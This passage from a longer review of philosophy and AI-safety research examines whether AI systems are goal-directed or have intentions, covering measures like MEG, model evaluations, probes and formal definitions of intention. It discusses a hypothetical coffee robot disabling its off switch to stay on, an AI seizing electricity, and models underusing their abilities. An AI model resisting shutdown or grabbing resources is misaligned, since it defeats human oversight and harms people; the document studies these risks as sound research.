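Whether something qualifies as an agent therefore depends partly on how else the observer could predict it. A chess program might seem to lose its beliefs once somebody has a computer fast enough to run its code ahead of time. Dennett can reply that this person, like the Martian, could compute every move but not see what the moves have in common. On this view, efficiency depends mainly on finding the pattern and less on speed of calculation.

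### Situations nobody has observed

The post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) recommended Dennett's account to AI researchers as an explanation of what agency is. In a comment, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed with most of the post but thought it could not support the argument that AI is dangerous.

That argument predicts that a system will do something new and disastrous once deployed. People usually explain this by saying that the system is an agent with the wrong goal. If "agent" means only that the intentional stance reliably predicts the system's behavior, then all the evidence that it is an agent comes from situations in which nobody died. Shah asks why anyone should expect the predictions to remain reliable when the predicted outcome is human extinction. There has to be some other reason to expect this, such as knowledge of the system's inner workings, a trend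 in the data, or an analysis of the kinds of solutions training tends to find.

jbkjr replied that one can require the predictions to hold in new situations as well. To build a description that does so, researchers would have to match the processes that actually produce the behaviour, and this takes extra assumptions about the system. The intentional stance would still explain what people mean by an agent, but it would not be enough to make the case for risk. Shah agreed.

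Dennett's original paper gives grounds for this complaint. He recommends the stance where there is reason to think that the system's design is close to optimal. Natural selection can supply that reason, but it only supports expecting creatures to respond appropriately to at least some of the more common events in their surroundings. If training does for an AI system what selection does for an animal, it supports predictions about situations like those in training, but not about uncommon events such as a chance to seize a data centre.

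### Putting a number on it

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's test into a formula. Its running example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese on the left or the right. The mouse notices which side the cheese is on and moves left or right.

The researcher begins with a causal model of the situation, which has variables for the position of the cheese, the mouse's move and whether the mouse gets the cheese. They then propose a utility function, say +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and work out how a mouse with that utility function would behave. A mouse might want cheese and still be clumsy, so they don't assume perfect play. For every average utility that the mouse could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. This way the prediction assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and its degree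 of success. Finally, they choose whichever of these policies best predicts what the mouse actually does and compare it with pure chance. Entropy is a measure of randomness, so the result is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the mouse's actual policy, and π′ ranges over the model policies for the utility function U. D is a decision, Pa_D are the variables that directly influence it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. E_π is the average over the mouse's actual behavior. The score is how much better the best goal-based prediction does than chance, added up over all the decisions.

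With two options, the best model policy is the one that goes for the cheese as often as the mouse does. If the mouse takes the cheese side 90 per cent of the time, the score is

0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 − log 0.5 = −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37

The values are in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. MacDermott and colleagues calculate the values for 80 and 100 per cent, and the others follow from it.

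| How often the mouse takes the cheese side | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The score measures how strongly the mouse's choices support the hypothesis that it is after the cheese, compared with chance. If the mouse never misses, each choice is twice as likely under that hypothesis as by chance, which adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the score. After ten such choices, the choices together are 1,024 times as likely under the hypothesis as by chance, and the total score is 6.9. Longer tasks therefore allow higher scores, so raw totals from different tasks are hard to compare.

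In the last row of the table, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the maximum score because its behaviour is as unlikely to be an accident as that of a mouse that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative when the mouse does worse than chance.

The measure has two other desirable properties. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, whereas a cruder method would rate the mouse as more goal-directed if the cheese were worth 2 instead of 1. A system also scores zero for any outcome it can't affect, so the stone scores zero.

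But MEG gives a thermostat that always switches the heater correctly 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse, as long as switching the other way would have been worse each time. Dennett wanted the agent description to work better than the alternatives, including a description of the system's design, while MEG compares it only with chance. An earlier method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, which MacDermott and colleagues discuss, is closer to Dennett's standard because it estimates the probability that a system is an agent as opposed to "just a device".

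The score also depends on which variables the researcher chooses. If the researcher allows utility functions over actions, any policy that always does the same thing in the same circumstances is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would be pointless. A system could also be strongly directed at something nobody thought to measure, and its score would then be misleadingly low.

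The measure also cannot always separate final goals from instrumental ones. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it will score at least as high for goal-directedness towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. They consider this useful because researchers can find evidence of long-term goals without waiting for long-term outcomes. But a high score for acquiring money, for example, would not show whether money was the system's final goal or a means to another.

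Shah's complaint fully applies to MEG. The score describes behaviour in the situations the system encounters, so it can change when those situations change. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the environment.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They mainly criticize MEG, and they support their view with several variations on the mouse example.

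In one example, a mouse is in a maze with no cheese. A mouse that is looking for cheese and a mouse that is wandering about do equally well there, so the measure can't distinguish them. MacDermott and colleagues answer that the score is zero because the mouse has no influence on whether it gets any cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available here, so every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. This seems to misread the zero. MacDermott and colleagues say that their score measures the evidence for goal-directedness, and that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals. Like the salmon whose stream has dried up, the mouse may have a goal it has no way to achieve, and an experimenter could learn more by putting some cheese in the maze.

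A harder problem is granularity, or how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might want to eat the cheese now or only to have it. For any description of a goal there is a slightly more specific one, and the mouse's behaviour so far may fit both. MacDermott and colleagues found a version of this problem in their experiments. They trained policies for a simulated world in which an agent has to reach a goal area next to a cliff, and they enlarged the area from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell because more ways of behaving now led to success. But when they let the algorithm search for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest squares of the goal area, so it looked strongly directed at those squares in particular, which was a narrower goal than the one it had been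 optimised for.

An experiment could answer some of these questions, for example by offering the mouse two kinds of cheese. Others may have no answer, because nothing in the mouse determines whether it wants cheese or mozzarella. That would make the goal vague but not a matter of opinion, just as a hill is not a matter of opinion even though nobody can say exactly where it begins.

In the last case, two mice move at the same time, and each can smell the cheese and see what the other decides. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop and the standard method for calculating probabilities no longer works. If the mice are competing, one might even walk away from the cheese as a bluff. Game theory offers ways to handle such cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a serious practical limitation, since AI agents increasingly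 work among people and other agents. But it is weak evidence that there is nothing to measure, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that a failure to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

The three cases show that a score is relative to a model, meaning a choice of variables, a level of detail and a set of circumstances. That does not make the score subjective, because two researchers who agree on the model will compute the same MEG score whatever their views about mice. In the same way, a passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 200 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, whoever measures it. Physicists can convert a speed from one frame of reference to another, but nobody has a general rule for converting scores between models or for choosing the variables in a causal model. A claim that an AI system is "highly goal-directed" is therefore incomplete unless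 it specifies the goal and the environment.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that if attributing goals is just a useful way to interpret a system, as Dennett holds, then several interpretations can be equally good, and no instrument can detect the real goal because there isn't one. This conclusion depends on a strong form of interpretationism, which realists such as Fodor reject. It also has limited practical importance, because researchers can test interpretations that lead to different predictions, and if two interpretations agree about every possible situation, it makes no difference to safety which is right. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful tools and ask mainly that researchers state their assumptions. They would prefer to simulate many agents interacting and watch what patterns develop.

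### Unable or unwilling

A mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time may care little about cheese or have a poor sense of smell. Its MEG score is 0.19 in either case. The difference matters a great deal for AI systems. If a model fails at a task because it lacks the skill, the next generation will probably do better, but a model that could have done the task and didn't presents a different kind of problem.

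Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by defining goal-directedness as the tendency to use whatever abilities one has for a given goal:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

A score of 1 means that the model did as well as it could, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, so random towers average 15 centimetres. In an invented example, one model could reach 18 centimetres if it made full use of its abilities but reaches only 17, so it scores 2/3. Another model is worse at estimating heights and could reach only 16.5 centimetres. It scores 1 because it reaches that height, even though its tower is shorter.

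Finding out what a model could have done is difficult, so Everitt and colleagues split the task into parts and tested each part alone. A model can measure a block any number of times, but every measurement contains a random error of about 10 per cent, so a careful model will average several measurements. The researchers first asked each model only for the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall the towers would be if the model estimated every block with the same accuracy and chose the two that seemed tallest. Other tasks required the models to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or to build such towers while some of their actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted them.

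All eight models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them, and its towers were not the best possible. GPT-4o was close to perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but it did no better than other models when it also had to work out the arrangement. The amount of text the models had to keep track of did not explain the drop. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do.

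The models ranked in roughly the same order on each task, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly general about each model. The models date from early 2025 or before, and far stronger ones have since replaced them, so the scores are no guide to current systems. The method can still be used on new models.

This measure rests on assumptions that could fail. The models must understand how the parts of a task fit together, or poor planning will look like a lack of effort. The parts must also demand less effort than the whole. And a low score applies only to the goal in the prompt. If developers trained a model to keep its answers short and finish quickly, it might skip measurements to pursue that goal instead.

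A high score is not always desirable either. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical rules require partial goal-directedness. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. The systems in Premise 3, which would use any available means, would score near the top of this scale.

### Looking inside

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds evidence from inside the model. The agent is GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. It gets a text map of a small maze and moves one square at a time towards a goal square. The map shows the whole maze, so the agent doesn't have to explore or remember anything, and the researchers can calculate the best move at every point.

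The researchers first tested the agent's behaviour in 300 mazes that varied in size and amount of wall. The agent chose an optimal move 97 per cent of the time in the smallest mazes and 79 per cent of the time in the largest. The researchers then reflected the mazes, rotated them by 90 degrees, transposed them, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes don't affect the difficulty, and none made a statistically significant difference to performance. A system that had only learned to move towards the bottom right corner would have done much worse after a rotation.

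Next the researchers added a locked door, so that the agent had to fetch a key before it could reach the goal. It succeeded in every run. Then they removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another maze two equally short routes led to the goal, and the agent took the one with a useless key on it about two thirds of the time. The researchers suspect that the model has learned from its training text that keys in games are worth having. If so, this is a small example of a habit from training competing with the goal in the prompt, which the researchers could not have detected from the successful runs with the locked door.

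They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity, to find out what the model represents in each square of the maze. The best probe got about 70 per cent of squares right. It almost always found the agent and the goal, but it tended to mark neighbouring squares as well, and it was poor at locating walls. The model apparently has a blurred map that captures well what matters most for the task.

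The map helps to explain the agent's mistakes. When a prediction from the intentional stance fails, Dennett advises checking first whether the agent was misinformed, and here the researchers could check. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to the map that the probe had recovered. In these cases the agent may have been heading for the goal with a bad map, and a purely behavioural test would have counted this against its goal-directedness. Some of the agreement will be coincidence, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal.

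Other probes tested for plans. A probe could predict the model's next move 42 per cent of the time before the model had written out any reasoning and 66 per cent of the time afterwards, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The best probe predicted five moves in a row correctly only 7 per cent of the time, though chance would give about 0.1 per cent. The map became harder to read after the reasoning, perhaps because the model then represented its next step in place of the whole maze.

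Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical of probes. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then tried to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. They did no better than chance, and concluded that goals are not directly encoded in a network, since different networks can do the same thing in different ways. But it is doubtful whether a network that sorts points into two groups has a goal, and they examined weights rather than the activity of a working agent. The maze study shows that some of what an agent needs for its goal can be read from its activity.

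Finding a map of the maze inside the model does not show that the model's goal is also represented there. A model could represent the location of the goal square without being disposed to go there, just as a person can know where the dentist is without intending to go. To find the goal, researchers would have to change the model's internal state and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. The maze researchers tried this by replacing parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a maze in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they did this in all layers at once, and only at the positions that held the maze or those immediately before the answer. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had found the map had no effect. The probes may therefore have detected a copy of the information that the model does not use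 to choose a move.

An answer to Shah depends on whether researchers can identify the state that steers an agent and show that changing it redirects the agent in many different settings. That would give them a reason to expect the same state to steer the agent in a setting nobody has tried. So far they can identify such a state and show its effect for a thermostat, but not for a language model in a maze.

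## What an intention is, and whether AI systems have any

People attribute intentions to one another by watching what others do and asking them why. Philosophers have tried to work out what makes these attributions correct, and computer scientists have turned some of their ideas into a test for machines.

### Three uses of the word

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe divided the subject of intention into three parts in *Intention*, a short book from the 1950s. Linne's *Intention and Reasons for Action* illustrates them with the example of moving a table. Someone who says "I am going to move the table" expresses an intention for the future. Someone who is deliberately moving the table is acting intentionally. If they are moving it so they can serve dinner on it, serving dinner is the intention with which they act.

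A person can have one of these without the others. They can intend to move the table tonight but fall ill before touching it, or move it intentionally for no particular reason. Premise 1 is mainly about the intention with which a system acts, because the danger comes from what the system is trying to bring about.

By Anscombe's test, an action is intentional if the question "Why are you doing that?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason. Someone who answers "I didn't realise I was" rejects the question, and so does someone whose leg jerked when the doctor tapped it. Someone who answers "no particular reason" accepts the question but has no further aim.

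Her best-known example is a man pumping poisoned water into a house. If someone keeps asking him why, he will say that he is moving his arm up and down to work the pump, working the pump to fill the tank, and filling the tank to poison the people who live there. Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, points out that these answers come in the reverse order of the man's own reasoning, which starts from the end and works back to the means. The pump also happens to click out a rhythm. If someone asks why he is beating that rhythm, he will say that he isn't trying to and that the pump just makes that noise. The same movements are therefore intentional as a poisoning but not as drumming. Donald Davidson made this idea part of his account of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his view that an action is something an agent does that is "intentional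 under some description".

A language model will readily answer the question "Why?", but its answer is weak evidence that it has an intention. It has learned from a great deal of text in which people explain themselves, so it could produce a plausible explanation whether or not that explanation describes what led to its action. A test for intention in machines should not rely on the explanations they give.

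### Why a plan is more than a belief and a desire

In the 1960s Davidson hoped to explain intentions in terms of beliefs and desires. On this account, if a woman moves a table with the intention of serving dinner on it, this means only that she wants to serve dinner and believes that moving the table will help, and her intention is not a further state of mind. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Davidson came to see that this account can't easily accommodate intentions for the future. If the woman falls ill before she touches the table, she still had an intention, but there is no action for her desire and belief to explain.

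Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that such intentions are plans, and that plans are a distinct kind of mental state. Suppose a woman could stop at either of two bookshops on her way home. She likes them equally and has time for only one, so her beliefs and desires don't settle which one to visit. Once she decides on the first shop, she works out which bus to take, turns down an invitation that would clash with the visit, and stops comparing the shops unless something new comes up. Her intention gives her a problem to solve, rules out some options and makes her less likely to reconsider.

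Intentions also have to meet stricter standards than desires. A person can rationally want to visit two shops while knowing there is time for only one, but it would be irrational to intend to visit both. A person can also have a strongest desire, and expect to act on it, while still regarding the question of what to do as open. So an intention is not just a strongest desire plus the belief that one will act on it, as someone who wants to reduce intentions to beliefs and desires might claim.

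On Bratman's account, people need plans because they have little time to think and must coordinate with others and with their own future selves. An agent that could work out the best action at every moment would have less use for plans. The coffee robot, for example, might recalculate its expected utility every second, never commit to a plan, and still disable its off switch. The argument about risk therefore doesn't require plans in Bratman's sense. Plans matter more for agents with limited computing power, which can hardly complete a project lasting months if they reconsider every decision each day.

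### The garage fire

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) mathematically defines the intention with which an agent acts. Roughly, an agent acted in order to cause an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

In the main example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the insurance is worth 50 to Bob, the fire costs him 10, and he doesn't care about the car.

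| | Bob burns the garage | Bob leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 50 − 10 = 40 | 0 |
| The insurer pays him either way | 40 | 50 |
| Something destroys Alice's car either way | 40 | 0 |

If the insurer were going to pay Bob anyway, he would do better to leave the garage alone, so he started the fire to get the money. If something else were going to destroy Alice's car anyway, he would still prefer to start the fire, so destroying the car was a side effect.

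The full definition compares policies, which can cover many decisions, and it can fix several outcomes at once:

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as under π in settings W]

π is the agent's policy, π′ is an alternative, and U is the agent's total utility. Y is a set of outcomes, and W is the set of circumstances in which the guarantee applies. The agent intended the outcomes in Y if the inequality holds and no smaller Y or W would satisfy it.

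The sets are there because people often act for several reasons. Suppose Bob dislikes Alice and values the loss of her car at 5. Burning the garage is now worth 45 to him, but a guaranteed payment of 50 would still stop him. He is glad about the car but did not start the fire to destroy it. If he values its loss at 20, burning is worth 60, and a guaranteed payment of 50 no longer stops him. Only a guarantee of both outcomes would, so he intended both. He intends the loss of the car once it is worth more to him than the 10 that the fire costs, which is also when he would start the fire for that reason alone.

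Ward and colleagues' definition of intention excludes lucky accidents. In their example, an algorithm recommends videos and scores a point whenever the user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, and the algorithm scores a point whatever it recommended. Under their definition, it did not intend the user to keep watching in this case, because its choice made no difference. An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner could lead to the opposite conclusion. If the user falling asleep was the best possible outcome for the algorithm, then under that definition it intended the user to watch only in that case.

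The calculation uses the agent's own beliefs about the world. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. As far as Louis knew, the pedestrian was somebody else, so although he wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, he did not run him over in order to kill him.

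### The coffee robot's off switch

In the earlier example, someone switches the robot off one time in ten, so leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9 and disabling it is worth 1. If the robot were guaranteed to stay on anyway, leaving the switch alone would also be worth 1, and the robot would have no reason to disable it. So if the robot does disable the switch, it does so in order to stay on. Strictly, it intentionally keeps itself on only in the one case in ten in which someone would have switched it off. If disabling the switch also blows a fuse and darkens the office, the darkness is a side effect, because leaving the switch alone would still be worth only 0.9 if the office were guaranteed to go dark.

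The robot therefore intends to stay on, although its only final goal is coffee. Ward and colleagues explain why by proving that, in a diagram of causes and effects, an agent can intend an outcome only if a path leads from its decision to the outcome and on to something it values. They also prove that any diagram with such a path can be filled in with numbers that make the agent intend the outcome. Earlier researchers had derived the same condition for instrumental goals. If premise 1 is true in this sense, the systems it describes can have the kind of instrumental intentions that premise 3 is about.

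Ward and colleagues' definition is narrower than some legal ones, which also include "indirect intent". This covers the almost certain side effects of what someone is trying to do. A person who blows up a plane to claim the insurance indirectly intends to kill the passengers. Ward and colleagues leave this out, so under their definition an AI system could kill people without intending to. If it diverted a city's electricity to its own computers, it would intend to get the electricity, and the blackout in the hospitals would be a side effect. The argument about risk allows for this, since its only claim is that the system's control would be bad for people.

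### Testing agents by what they do

Nobody can write down GPT-4's utility function or its picture of the world. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural version of the test, in which the researcher fixes an outcome so that the agent's actions can't affect it, then checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. A change is evidence that the agent was acting to bring about that outcome. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always finds the best policy, however the researcher changes the environment, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

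Ward and colleagues first apply the test to agents that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. One agent trained on this version ran past a coin that the researchers had placed in front of it and continued to the end, so getting the coin was evidently not enough of a reason for what it did. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end of the level when the coin was right in front of it, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin. Both agents would have looked equally good at collecting coins in the standard version. The test is imperfect here because putting a coin in front of an agent makes success easy but doesn't guarantee it.

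Ward and colleagues next tested GPT-4. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call an ambulance and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this change as evidence that the first answer was meant to get the user to seek help.

In another test, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple. The apple is an important control because a language model may change its answer after almost any change to the prompt. When they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it worked towards "monkey" first and then "banana".

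The last example went wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the refusal means GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have recognised this from the start, and the word "C-4" made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, it may have intended to inform the user.

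As the example shows, the behavioural test assumes that the researcher's description of the situation matches the agent's, and that fixing the outcome does not also change the agent's goals. It also assumes that the agent adapts well to changes, and Ward and colleagues admit that it is unclear how far this is true of language models. Their GPT-4 tests were demonstrations with a few prompts, so they provide little evidence of how often GPT-4 behaves this way.

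The test is also broad enough to include a thermostat. If someone warms a room to 20 degrees with a wood stove, the thermostat leaves the heating off, so by this test it was heating the room in order to make it warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate for systems that more closely fit the model of a rational agent. The test can still distinguish the outcomes a system is working towards from side effects, and the argument about risk depends on that distinction. Many philosophers think that an intention requires more than the test measures.

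### Can a language model mean anything?

An intention has to be about something, and it has to guide action. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein accordingly ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They argue that language models do have such internal states, because they satisfy the conditions set by all the main philosophical theories of representation. Depending on the theory, an internal state must carry information about the world, affect behaviour, support sensible reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, or result from a process of selection.

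One of their main examples is a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Probes could read from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers left all the games that start with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, the model did just as well on those games. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, add that changing this representation of the board changed the model's behaviour. This is stronger evidence than the maze study provided, because changing the map in a single layer in that study had no effect on the agent's moves.

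Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models lack the intentions that meaning requires. Their first premise is that a speaker's intentions determine what the speaker's words mean. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. Most people would judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal, even though everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. They extend this to all language, arguing that any string of letters could mean endlessly many things, so something must connect a speaker to one set of conventions. That connection can be an implicit intention, which the speaker needn't be able to describe. In Sita's case, her thought about the animal leads her to use the word "bat".

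Their second premise is that language models don't have even implicit intentions of this kind. A model breaks text into tokens, which often aren't meaningful units, and gives "bat" the same numerical code whichever meaning the word has. Its training teaches it only which tokens tend to follow which. Randomness in the choice of tokens can also make its answers to the same question inconsistent.

This premise is weaker than the first. The code for "bat" is the same only at the start. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that each layer of the network updates a word's representation using the words before it, so the model can represent "bat" differently after "cricket" than after "cave". Training also no longer teaches only prediction, since reinforcement learning can reward a model for solving a problem correctly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's deeper argument is that nothing about a list of numbers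 makes it represent animals rather than something else. But the same is true of a pattern of firing neurons considered by itself. The theories that Goldstein and Levinstein survey are attempts to explain what else representation requires, and most of them don't depend on what the system is made of.

Lederman and Mahowald begin *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* by defending the view that a language model is like a library or a photocopier. A photocopied biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because its author intended it to, even though the photocopier has no intentions. They argue that even new sentences from a language model can inherit meaning in this way, since the model takes its words from human text and reliably combines them in ways people can understand.

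New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for them and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training text, where nobody calls him Marion Starlight.

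The intention might come from a human, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates. The people who rated the model's answers can't be essential, because models without that stage of training also seem able to do the task. The developers may have built the model for some other purpose, such as measuring how probable sentences are. The user's intentions aren't needed either, since a random process could have produced the same prompt. Lederman and Mahowald find the fourth candidate, the reader, the most promising. But readers can also find meaning in marks left in sand by the wind, so a theory based on readers has to explain why the model's text has meaning and those marks don't. On standard theories, someone who introduces a name must intend it to refer to something. The simplest explanation is that the model had such an intention, which interpretationists can easily accept. Lederman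 and Mahowald regard this as some evidence, but not proof, that language models have intentions.

Both sides thus rely on the view that a new name needs an intention behind it. Lederman and Mahowald treat the apparent meaning of "Marion Starlight" as evidence that the model has intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the model has no intentions and infer that its words have no meaning. They explain the appearance of meaning as a useful pretence by readers. The dispute depends on whether the name really refers to Robespierre or only seems to, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would settle this.

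The argument about risk doesn't depend on the answer. If a language model agent issues a command to delete a database, the computer deletes it whether or not the model meant anything by "delete". Researchers can still ask whether the agent would have issued the command if the database were already gone. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion is about what words mean, and a system could lack the intention to communicate but still pursue other goals very effectively.

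### Many beliefs and one desire

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) tries to be as generous to language models as possible. He adopts Dennett's approach and asks which beliefs and desires help to predict what they write. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also said that Balzac was not in Rome that day, and that a fan wanting to see the place should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted these answers without attributing to the model a belief about where the wedding took place. By this standard, the model has millions of beliefs.

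Dennett attributes to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and Frankish argues that a language model has no needs. It gains nothing by informing or warning anyone. He compares it to a chess computer, whose moves make sense if it wants only to play chess. In his view, a chatbot likewise has a single desire, to play what he calls the "chat game" by giving replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. It may also have instrumental desires to produce particular replies, but it isn't trying to inform the user about Balzac.

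This conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because a single final goal is enough to give the coffee robot an intention to stay on. Frankish was also writing about chatbots that could only produce text. He argues that we shouldn't interpret people as merely playing the chat game, since what they say is part of a vast web of other behaviour that makes sense only if they have many desires. Language model agents now have some of this other behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that break a task into parts, write a plan, run tests and try something else when the plan fails. Someone could still say that such an agent is only playing a game, but a game whose moves include running commands on a real computer has real effects.

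Written plans of this kind are also the closest thing language models have to intentions in Bratman's sense. Researchers could test how close they are by altering a plan partway through a task. If the agent follows the altered plan, looks for ways to carry it out and rejects options that conflict with it, the plan plays much of the role Bratman gives to intentions. If the agent carries on as before, the plan was not guiding its actions.

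### Sampling and choosing

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a random process then usually picks one. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that this process involves no choice. Keshet's premise is that moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to a course of action. Such an agent must have thoughts that are meaningful to it, not only to observers, and must be able to regard its actions as its own. Keshet holds that this kind of agency is the free will needed for responsibility, and concludes that language models lack it and so aren't morally responsible for anything.

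Keshet is right that randomness is not the same as choice, since a die has six possible results but doesn't choose among them. This is also a problem for Attah's proposal that language models have communicative intentions in a weak sense because they have "degrees of freedom within a system of choices". Freire and colleagues discuss this proposal and reply that a large range of possible outputs may not be enough, and that it may also matter whether the system has its own goals and takes part in joint activities with others.

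But randomness doesn't rule out an intention either. A mouse that goes to the cheese nine times in ten is still trying to get it. Developers can also remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and that would hardly give a model intentions it lacked before. Whether the model is working towards something depends on how it arrives at the probabilities. Keshet writes that models learn to predict text and that sampling plays no part in training, but this describes only the first stage. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model generates its own answers by sampling, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. This process could produce behaviour aimed at results, though it doesn't show that the model takes responsibility for its answers.

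Keshet's conclusion is about responsibility, and it could be true of a very dangerous machine, such as a homing missile, which nobody would blame. If Keshet is right, people should hold developers and users responsible for what an AI system does, but the system may still resist being switched off. The argument bears more directly on premise 2, because an agent that can commit itself can also fail by its own standards.

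### Stable enough to have an aim

Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have stable enough dispositions to count as having desires and intentions, but they give several reasons for doubt. An agent's goals come from the user's prompt. Each session starts without memories of earlier ones. There is no clear order of priority among the prompt, the developers' instructions and the effects of training. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can lead to very different behaviour, which they consider potentially the most serious problem.

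The source of a goal makes little difference to the argument about risk. The coffee robot got its goal from its owner and still had reason to disable its off switch. The lack of memory matters more, because an agent that forgets everything at the end of a session can't carry out a year-long plan. But developers can give an agent a file of notes to read at the start of each session, and an agent can do some kinds of damage in an afternoon.

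Instability affects the behavioural notion of intention, unlike the objections about meaning and responsibility. The behavioural test is to change the situation and see whether the agent still acts as if it had the same aim. If rewording the prompt changes the aim, the test may give a different answer each time, and there may be no fact about what the agent is trying to do that holds across prompts.

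Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each session may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that the agent playing chess in one session has no interest in the poem written in another. Or the same goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different behaviour. These replies differ in their implications for safety. If each session is a separate agent, tests of one session are weak evidence about the aims of the next, but the sessions also share no lasting aim. If there is one underlying goal, many copies of a model could work towards it without needing to agree on anything.

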